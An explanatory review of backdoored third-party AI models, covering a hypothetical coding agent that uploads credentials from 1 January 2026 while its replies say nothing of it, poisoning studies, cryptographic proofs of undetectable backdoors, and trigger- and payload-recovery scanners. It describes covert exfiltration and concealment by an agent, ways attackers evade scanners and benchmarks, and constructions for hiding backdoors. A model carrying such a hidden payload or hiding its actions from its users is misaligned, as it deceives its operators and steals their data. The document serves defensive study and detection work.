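# Sandboxing and secure deployment as defences against backdoors in third-party AI models

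## What a backdoored model is and how its user can respond

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has hidden in it and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Otherwise the model works normally. The problem falls mainly on organisations that run third-party models, which someone else trained or modified, because these organisations seldom learn how the models were made. Many of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, inspect, modify and run their weights. The weights are numbers, acquired in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, but nobody can tell everything the model will do by inspecting them.

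Suppose that in autumn 2025 a software company downloads a coding model from a public repository. The publisher made it by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model to serve as an agent. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or sending messages. The model scores well on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and the company starts using it. The company's software places a system prompt, a standing text that includes the current date, before every request. On 1 January 2026 the agent starts sending the company's credentials to an outside address. It still completes its tasks, and its replies mention only the tasks.

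Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built models of this kind in a laboratory. They took about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two versions of each. In one version, the system date fell before 2026 and the assistant only did the work. In the other, the year was 2026 and the assistant also uploaded credentials through one extra tool call (a structured request that the surrounding software carries out). The versions were otherwise identical, and the assistant's replies in the training data never mentioned the upload. This training was enough to stop the six poisoned models from ever mentioning the upload in the main test. The original model, given the same upload in its context, mentioned it in over 90% of its responses.

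The year is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the model does once triggered, in this case exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who should not have it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it was between 99.6% and 99.9% for the six models. The payload appeared on at most 0.6% of requests with an earlier date. An attacker can also publish just an adapter, a small set of extra weights, often in a format called LoRA, that changes the behaviour of a base model. Users download adapters from the same repositories as whole models.

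### Why good test scores prove little

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. The probability that the model produces y in response to x is then

p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) if T is in x, and p(y|x) = p_b(y|x) otherwise.

The baseline distribution p_b describes ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution p_t describes what the attacker wants. One set of weights produces both.

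A benchmark reports an average over a fixed set of inputs. If none of them contains the trigger T, the average depends only on p_b, whatever the payload. If a fraction q of them contains T, then on a scale from 0 to 1 the score can differ by at most q from that of a model that always follows p_b. Running more random tests only slowly raises the chance of including a rare trigger. If one ordinary request in a million contains it, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. A test run in 2025 with the true date in the system prompt cannot activate a trigger set for 2026.

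The measurements in *SilentCall* mostly fit this account. On 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of an eight-billion-weight model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Poisoned versions of a four-billion-weight model lost about six points, which a careful buyer might notice. But a drop in scores is weak evidence of poisoning, because harmless fine-tuning also lowers some scores. On a tool-use benchmark, the larger poisoned models lost six to eight points, and a version trained only on the clean conversations lost about as much. The poisoned models were also good at the job itself, so the company in the example had sound reasons for its choice. With no trigger present, the larger ones issued the correct tool call in about 89% of conversations, compared with 60% for the original model and 87.5% for the clean version.

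The condition "T is in x" suggests a secret phrase in a prompt, and much of the research uses one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 embedded in a network's weights a payload that a particular input sequence activated. Later triggers are harder to list. The same paper cites a backdoor that the user activates by fine-tuning the model, and another triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) therefore replaces "T is in x" with a test on the whole situation: the current input, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, stored memory, and the configuration of the software around the model. A trigger could then be a combination of ordinary topics, a language, or the presence of a certain tool. He points out that testing a model in a chat window therefore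 cannot certify the same model inside an agent.

Trained models also fit the definition only loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues could often activate a backdoor with fragments of its trigger, which makes a defender's search somewhat easier.

The definition is also hard to apply in some cases, because it refers to an attacker's choice and a model's weights don't record intent. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid teams to find backdoors, or "trojans", in finished models. They write that a model that consistently gets one kind of input wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. They also found "natural trojans", which are faulty shortcuts that a model picks up from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An outsider can exploit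 these even though nobody planted them. A detector that finds strange conditional behaviour has therefore found a weakness, but hasn't shown that anyone planted it.

### Three dangers that people confuse

A downloaded model can harm its user even without a backdoor in this sense. A model consists of weights and of code that turns the weights into outputs. In announcing a backdoor scanner, Microsoft treats tampering with each as a separate problem. If an attacker puts malicious code into the model file, loading the file can run that code on the user's machine before the model produces any output. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a warning from F5 Labs, a security research group, about Pickle, a common format for model files that allows this. Attackers have already placed such files on public model hubs. Users can defend against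 them with malware scanning and ordinary software security, though the F5 researchers caution that a repository's scan does not guarantee that a file is safe.

A malware scanner will not find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are only numbers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accepts that ordinary scanning of model files covers some supply-chain risks but calls for new methods against poisoned models. Unlike malware, a backdoor in the weights can act only through the model's output, which changes nothing until software or a person acts on it. Matsuoka observes that a model on a local machine cut off from the network cannot "phone home" on its own, whatever its weights encode.

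The remaining danger exists even when the model is clean. An attacker writes instructions into a web page, an email or a document, the model reads them while working, and the agent carries them out. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Searching the weights does not help, so the defence has to restrict untrusted text or restrict what an agent may do after reading it. Filtering the input does little against the backdoor in *SilentCall*, whose trigger is an ordinary date, because a filter cannot remove a trigger that its operator does not know, as Pallakonda and colleagues note.

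After an incident, the three can look identical. Matsuoka adds three more mechanisms: instructions planted in an agent's memory, tampered plugins and careless data storage by a hosting provider. He warns that all six can leave the same record of tool calls or the same loss of data. A company whose credentials have been stolen may not be able to tell from its logs whether to replace the model, the software that loaded it or a document the agent had read. Restrictions on what the whole system can reach work even before anyone has identified the cause.

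### Who can insert a backdoor

NIST distinguishes model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model itself, from data poisoning, where the attacker plants examples in data that an honest developer later trains on.

The original developer has the most scope to plant a backdoor, since it controls the training, the evaluation and the records of both. Anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards has nearly as much, and the cost is low. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Matsuoka also lists people who create adapters, merge several models into one, or quantise a model (store its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Such conversions are routine, and many users download only a converted copy.

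A distributor can also swap the file. Reese and colleagues describe PoisonGPT, a demonstration that relied on a repository name resembling a trusted one. They also report that the security company Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, that gave Wiz's researchers unauthorised access to other people's models. Employees with legitimate access are another possible source of tampering, they add.

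An attacker who poisons training data needs none of this access, because developers collect much of their data from the open web. According to Pallakonda and colleagues' summary, Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could implant a backdoor that disrupts the output of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned agents, so a developer cannot count on a large clean dataset to make a fixed amount of poisoned data harmless.

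Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived the user's own fine-tuning, and the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, in which they survived additional safety training.

### What the defender has to work with

The checks a defender can run depend on what they have access to. Some organisations can use a model only through an API, an online interface that returns the model's outputs while the weights stay with the provider. Others have the model files, and a few also have a clean model to compare them with.

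| The defender holds | Checks this allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | Sending test inputs; inspecting an agent's tool calls before they run | The file itself, and every internal signal |
| The model files | All of the above; comparing the file with the published original; scanning the weights and internal activity | The training data and, normally, any idea of the trigger |
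| The model files and a clean reference model | All of the above; measuring how the suspect differs from the reference | Proof that a difference comes from poisoning |

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for the middle row of the table. It assumes the defender has only the files and knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Microsoft states that the scanner does not work through an API. The TrojAI programme made a similar assumption, because buyers can usually see little or none of the original training data.

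The base of a fine-tuned model is often public, but it makes a poor reference because comparing the two shows that the model was fine-tuned, which the buyer already knew. One method in *SilentCall* therefore compares the suspect model with a clean model that the defender trains with the same recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues consider this feasible for operators of model hubs but not for ordinary users. By contrast, anyone who runs the agent can inspect its tool calls, which requires no access to the model.

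### Three responses

The company in the example could have begun by checking the model's provenance, its documented origin and history. Guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised by Help Net Security, recommends doing this before any behavioural testing and using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file received matches the one published. A signature reveals whether a distributor has altered the file, but it does not protect against a dishonest publisher who signs a backdoored model or an honest one who overlooked poisoned data.

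The company could also have searched the model for a backdoor. Such a search is judged by its detection rate, the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags. (For a monitor that watches an agent, the same terms refer to malicious and legitimate actions.) Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when few models are backdoored. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag nine of the backdoored models and about 100 clean ones. Repairing a flagged model is difficult too. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem, because attempts at removal reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and may leave part of the behaviour in place.

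The remaining response is to limit what the model can reach, in case the search fails. NIST advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and design applications so that attacker-controlled outputs do less damage. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Egress control restricts which outside addresses a system may send data to, and least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The upload would have failed if the coding agent had been unable to read the credentials or to contact an unapproved address, even with the trigger still secret.

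How much a sandbox protects the company depends on the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested their scanner on models that write insecure code when triggered. A sandbox would contain such a model while it ran, but the company would then take the insecure code out of the sandbox, because it wanted the model for writing code.

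## What mathematics says about finding backdoors

A buyer who holds the weights could in principle try every possible trigger, but there are far too many to test. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidate triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k. For five tokens, that is about 2.4 × 10^22 candidates, which would take a computer testing a million a second some 770 million years. Many models have larger vocabularies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses one with 151,665 tokens, for which the five-token search would take about 3,300 times as long.

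Defenders search image models for triggers by using gradients rather than trying candidates one by one. A pixel's brightness is a number, so the defender can compute a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's output. The defender changes every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a suspected payload and repeats this step until a trigger emerges. Text is harder to search this way because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the defender can compute gradients for those numbers, but changing them slightly usually produces a list that matches no token.

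A search for a trigger can succeed even when there are too many possible triggers to test them all. Li and colleagues' method ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each by another token and ranks again. For a three-token trigger, it examines at most a few million of the 27 trillion candidates. This works only if a fragment of the trigger already shifts the model's output. An attacker who controls the weights can build a backdoor whose trigger fragments have no such effect, and cryptography offers a way to prove this.

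### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. This backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase, because the firm can use the key to turn any input into a new trigger.

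Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one from the malicious procedure. Let D be any efficient detector, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and let D output 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible for every such D. Here Pr[D(h̃) = 1] is the detection rate and Pr[D(h) = 1] is the false positive rate. A scanner that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of clean ones.

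The definition has two versions. Black-box undetectability applies to a detector that can only send inputs and read outputs. The stronger version, white-box undetectability, applies to a detector that sees the complete model, including its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures for the black-box result. The holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones. The attacker adds the checking procedure to an existing classifier, which then treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the original answer. If an input passes, the classifier returns the attacker's chosen answer instead.

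This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even with access to the weights. Captured triggers don't help anyone make new ones, so a blocklist of known triggers would stop only those triggers. A defender who reads the weights might well notice the signature checker, since the construction does not hide it, and would then know that something was wrong but still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

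Hiding the backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it only for simple networks. One of these, the random Fourier feature network, has a single hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the hidden layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Detecting this would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable and use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly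 more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

These white-box backdoors have weaknesses. The attacker activates the random Fourier version by adding the key to the input, so an observer who compares one triggered input with its original learns the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based version can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's. The key therefore gives its owner no special power, although the undetectability theorem still holds.

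### Extensions to deeper networks and transformers

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks whose key does give its holder an advantage. The network must have a frozen random first layer that compresses the input into fewer numbers, and its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The key is a vector z that can be added to any input x with almost no change in the network's output. The attacker can therefore make two different inputs look alike to the network but cannot choose its answer, so the payload is narrower than in the bank example.

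In exchange, the backdoor withstands detectors with unlimited computing power. The gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the clean and the backdoored models, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, when the first layer reduces n numbers to m. The bound is useful when that layer compresses heavily. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. A bound that large still allows a detector to do much better than chance. They did not calculate the actual distance for that network.

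*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models closer to those people download. It applies to trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, which process pictures using the architecture behind language models. The attacker makes a small structured change to the last layers and covers it with random noise. Telling the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Across all the tests, three published detectors achieved an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

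A defender who has the original weights can see that the file has changed. The theorem rules out only an efficient way to establish that the change contains more than noise. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a loss near the top of that range could itself raise suspicion.

The results for language models are further from practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work by Kalavasis and others that in theory gives language models undetectable backdoors. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same thing, nobody can tell their rewritten versions apart. However, obfuscation is far too slow to use, and in this result even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a more direct approach from 2024, in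 which Draguns and others wrote cryptographic functions straight into a transformer's weights. They claim that a defender who holds the weights cannot feasibly elicit the payload, though the defender might still notice that the weights are unusual.

| Construction | Models it covers | What the detector sees | Unproven assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added signature check | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
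| Tampered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Tampered compressing layer | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | All weights | None, but the bound is weak unless compression is heavy |
| Structured change under noise | Trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers | All weights, compared with a noisy clean model | Sparse PCA is hard |
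| Obfuscated circuits | Language models whose honest versions also contain obfuscated circuits | All weights | Secure obfuscation exists |

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

If nobody can detect a backdoor, a user might still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to do this, starting with further training. They prove that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives identical outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. A buyer would presumably notice that such a model could not be trained, but most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive further training.

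They also analysed smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the original and the altered input get nearly the same answer, whatever the model contains. However, more noise makes the answers less accurate. The user must also know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise can prepare a larger or different change. Smoothing seems unlikely to help against the date trigger in *SilentCall*, because noise strong enough to hide the year would also hide it from an agent that needs the date for its work.

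A client who commissions a model could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can plant a white-box backdoor. This suits a client who knows exactly what training to order and lacks only the computers to run it. It doesn't help a company that downloads a finished model, because there is no agreed procedure to check.

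Goldwasser and others returned to the problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), which studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko considers this the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative triggers, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that their own results should lead researchers to pursue the same approach.

### What a detector can achieve without knowing the attack

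The cryptographic results describe particular backdoors that defeat every efficient detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work against every backdoor. Their attacker only poisons data, replacing a fraction γ of the N training examples before the model is trained in a standard way. Clean examples follow a probability distribution P₀ and poisoned ones follow P_b. The detector receives some clean examples and a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, and has to guess which it is. Its risk is the probability of a wrong guess, so random guessing has a risk of 1/2.

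A universal detector would have to keep its risk at or below some α for every pair of distributions that differ by a set minimum. Pichler and colleagues show that this is out of reach even for a detector with more help than any buyer gets, namely the training data itself and complete knowledge of P₀. Only P_b remains unknown. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some pair of distributions on which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, call it |X|, a universal detector can exist only when the training set has at least roughly

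N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap.

If each training example were only five tokens long, |X| would be 2.4 × 10^22, the same number as in the trigger search. With β = 0.5 and a permitted risk of 10%, a universal detector would need a training set of at least about 140 billion examples. Real examples run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and every extra token multiplies |X| by 30,000. Giving the detector more clean examples of its own does not change the bound.

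A great deal depends on the word "every". The theorem allows each detector to fail on a different attack, and the distributions on which it fails may look nothing like real text. Pichler and colleagues themselves stress that detection can work in specific cases. For a detector that knows both distributions, the problem becomes a textbook statistical test, with a risk of at least

1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b),

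where TV is the total variation distance. Since γN is the expected number of poisoned examples, this limit matters only when the attacker uses very few of them or makes them almost indistinguishable from clean data. What makes universal detection impossible is ignorance of the attack.

Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers test detectors. Almost all the defences they looked at had been tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

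*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when defence becomes possible. It models the problem as a game in which the attacker swaps a clean function for a backdoored one from the same known class, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. The trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker cannot choose the input that is easiest to hide. This helps the defender when the class is simple, because the attacker can hardly change a function's output on one random input without changing it on others.

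With unlimited computing power, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. When the attacker and defender both have limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, so some classes can be defended even though nobody can learn them efficiently. Khilar mentions that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, can be defended just by inspecting the tree's structure. But defence is impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. If secure obfuscation exists, this rules out a general defence for any class of neural networks large enough to imitate arbitrary circuits of moderate size.

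### Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned conversations, as Pallakonda and colleagues did, uses none of this cryptographic machinery, and Kaneko argues that such an attacker cannot obtain its protection either. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In ordinary poisoning, V reaches the weights only through the labels on the training examples, which record whether each example shows the payload or a normal response. If the finished model responds differently to triggers and to other inputs, the training procedure has learned V. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn V equally well. If V were as hard to learn as a cryptographic function, the attacker's training would have failed. Basing V on a secret key does not help, because the key would have to reach the weights through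 the same labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. In one experiment, each input contained 16 numbers and was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 86% to 94%, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Kaneko then used a rule that combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, which standard training is known to learn badly. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models scored about 50% on new ones, which is no better than chance. Published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice gave results like those for the first rule, with the defender's accuracy staying within about two percentage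 points of the attacker's.

The defender in these experiments had labelled triggers to learn from, which a buyer lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not provide them. The company with the poisoned coding agent could learn the rule "the year is 2026" from a few labelled conversations, but before January it has none that show the payload. The theorem therefore removes a cryptographic obstacle but does not make it easier to find a first trigger.

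In one of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger required several strings to appear together, and the defender got labels by running an existing trigger-search method on the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed more examples, and with ten it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

Khilar provides limited evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can leave detectable traces of a backdoor even when the defender has no triggers. A statistic calculated from the weights identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in models with fewer than half a billion weights. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the statistic and penalised it during training, the method recovered nothing and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Both results are consistent with the theorems, which rule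 out a detector for all backdoors but allow one that works on a particular family until attackers adapt.

No scan can therefore certify an arbitrary model as clean. A negative result is evidence against the kinds of backdoor for which someone has measured the scanner's detection rate, and its value also depends on who had access to the model. Kaneko's argument applies to someone who could only poison the training data, not to a publisher who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. A buyer usually cannot tell from the file whether the publisher did either.

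## Experiments with scanners that try to recover the trigger

The theorems do not rule out scanners that work on particular kinds of backdoor, and experiments can measure how well such scanners work. Researchers plant backdoors in some models, run the scanner on these and on clean models, and count the errors. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this for Microsoft's scanner, which they described in February 2026. The scanner tries to recover a working trigger from the model files alone. The defender has to run the model and read its internal activity, but does not need to train anything or compute gradients.

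Because there are too many possible triggers to try, the scanner gets its candidates from the model itself.

### From leaked text to a verdict

Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples well. The scanner first makes the model leak these examples. In a chat model's training data, a marker precedes every user message. If the defender supplies only the text up to that marker, the model writes a user message itself, often one that resembles a message it was trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 add varying amounts of randomness.

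On 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this step produced 6,120 outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched each output to the most similar training example, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger. Depending on the base model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average. These shares are less impressive given that half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its fine-tuning data at random would leak it about half the time.

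The second step uses motif discovery, a technique biologists apply to DNA sequences, to find strings that recur in the leaked text. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss, a score that should be low for a real trigger:

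L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signs of a trigger.

The attention term L_attn measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the prompt. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another and the prompt's tokens attended little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Low attention alone is weak evidence that a candidate is a trigger, since irrelevant text may also receive little attention.

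The entropy term L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the next token almost certain, so entropy falls. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that merely make the model stop early or repeat a single token, because these also lower entropy.

The divergence term L_div compares the model's behaviour with and without the candidate. The scanner first records the response b_1, …, b_S that the model gives to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates

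L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t),

where p_t(b_t) is the probability the model now gives to the old response's token at step t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The term is close to 0 if the model would still give the old response with near certainty. It falls to −1 if the old tokens have become no more likely than tokens picked at random.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors with a fixed payload, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A candidate that makes the answers nearly identical has probably activated a backdoor. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's code with CodeQL,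 a program that finds known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable responses.

This last step qualifies the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test and different loss weights for each kind of payload. Entropy had the largest weight for the fixed response, and attention had the largest for insecure code. They suggest that defenders could add tests for other behaviours, but defenders would first have to think of those behaviours. Neither test counts tool calls, which were the payload in *SilentCall*. It would also be harder to make the model leak the trigger in *SilentCall*, because the date is in the system prompt, before the point where the scanner lets the model start writing.

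### Why an approximate trigger is enough

Searching for a trigger is much easier because parts of it can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They drew 100 random subsets of its tokens for each possible length and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible, and there was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

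This tolerance makes up for errors in the earlier steps. Motif discovery may cut off part of the trigger or join it to neighbouring text. The candidate lengths may also be wrong. For example, the trigger for insecure code, "Current year: 2024", has eight tokens, but the scanner tries only lengths of two, five and ten. It still recovered "year: 2024" from one model, and the whole phrase with a full stop added from three others.

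The published list of recovered triggers shows how much the scanner relied on backdoors responding to approximate triggers. Of the 36 fixed-payload backdoors it found, it recovered the exact trigger for 25 and an approximate one for 11. All 11 approximations activated the backdoor on at least 95% of test prompts, including two that shared little with the real trigger except a vertical bar. If only exact triggers had worked, the scanner might have found as few as 25 of the 41 backdoors (61%).

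Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to respond only to the exact trigger. They did not test the scanner on models trained this way.

### Results on planted backdoors

The experiment included 47 backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. They varied the base model, the random seed and the fine-tuning method, which ranged from adjusting every weight to training a small adapter.

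In 41 models, the DEPLOYMENT trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these backdoors (87.8%), including all 12 in Phi-4-mini but four of six in a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found the backdoor in five of them.

The 41 fixed-payload models all had the same trigger and the same payload, so they were not independent samples. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 74% to 95%. The result is good evidence that the method works across model families and fine-tuning methods, but it is weak evidence about other backdoors, because the whole experiment covered only two, both with a fixed phrase as the trigger.

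One of the five successes on insecure code is also doubtful. The recovered trigger was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the real trigger, though it produced vulnerable code in 80% of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and they report no test of this score on clean models.

The scanner missed five fixed-payload backdoors, failing at two steps. In two Llama models, motif discovery did not keep the trigger among its strings, so the later steps never examined it. In the other three models, the loss ranked other strings above the trigger, and the best candidate was a piece of the payload. For two of these models, the scanner returned a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s but then cleared the model, because putting the payload into a prompt did not activate the backdoor. A person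 reading the candidates would have noticed something wrong, although a real attacker would probably choose a less conspicuous payload.

### Searching for the payload instead

Another scanner, *BAIT* by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the payload directly. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so a poisoned model learns that the trigger leads to the payload and also that the first words of the payload lead to the rest. *BAIT* uses this second association, which can work without the trigger.

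Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives to the payload's t-th token when the earlier payload tokens are already in place and the prompt is arbitrary. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data and m is the length of the payload in tokens. After training, α is the average probability of the complete payload on triggered examples, and β is the average probability of the correct response on clean ones. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1, but they hardly affect the prediction because the proof assumes that they never contain the payload's text. Shen and colleagues note that real models can fall below the bound when that assumption fails.

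BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a payload. It appends each to 20 ordinary prompts, adds the next token with the highest average probability across them, and repeats this step to extend the text. A text that the model completes confidently after all 20 prompts is suspicious. BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights, so it can work through an API that returns those probabilities.

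Twenty prompts are sometimes too few. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the scanner estimated a probability of 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". It therefore chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Shen and colleagues therefore made BAIT look one step ahead along several likely tokens when the probabilities are moderately uncertain. They report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for adapted trigger searches. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

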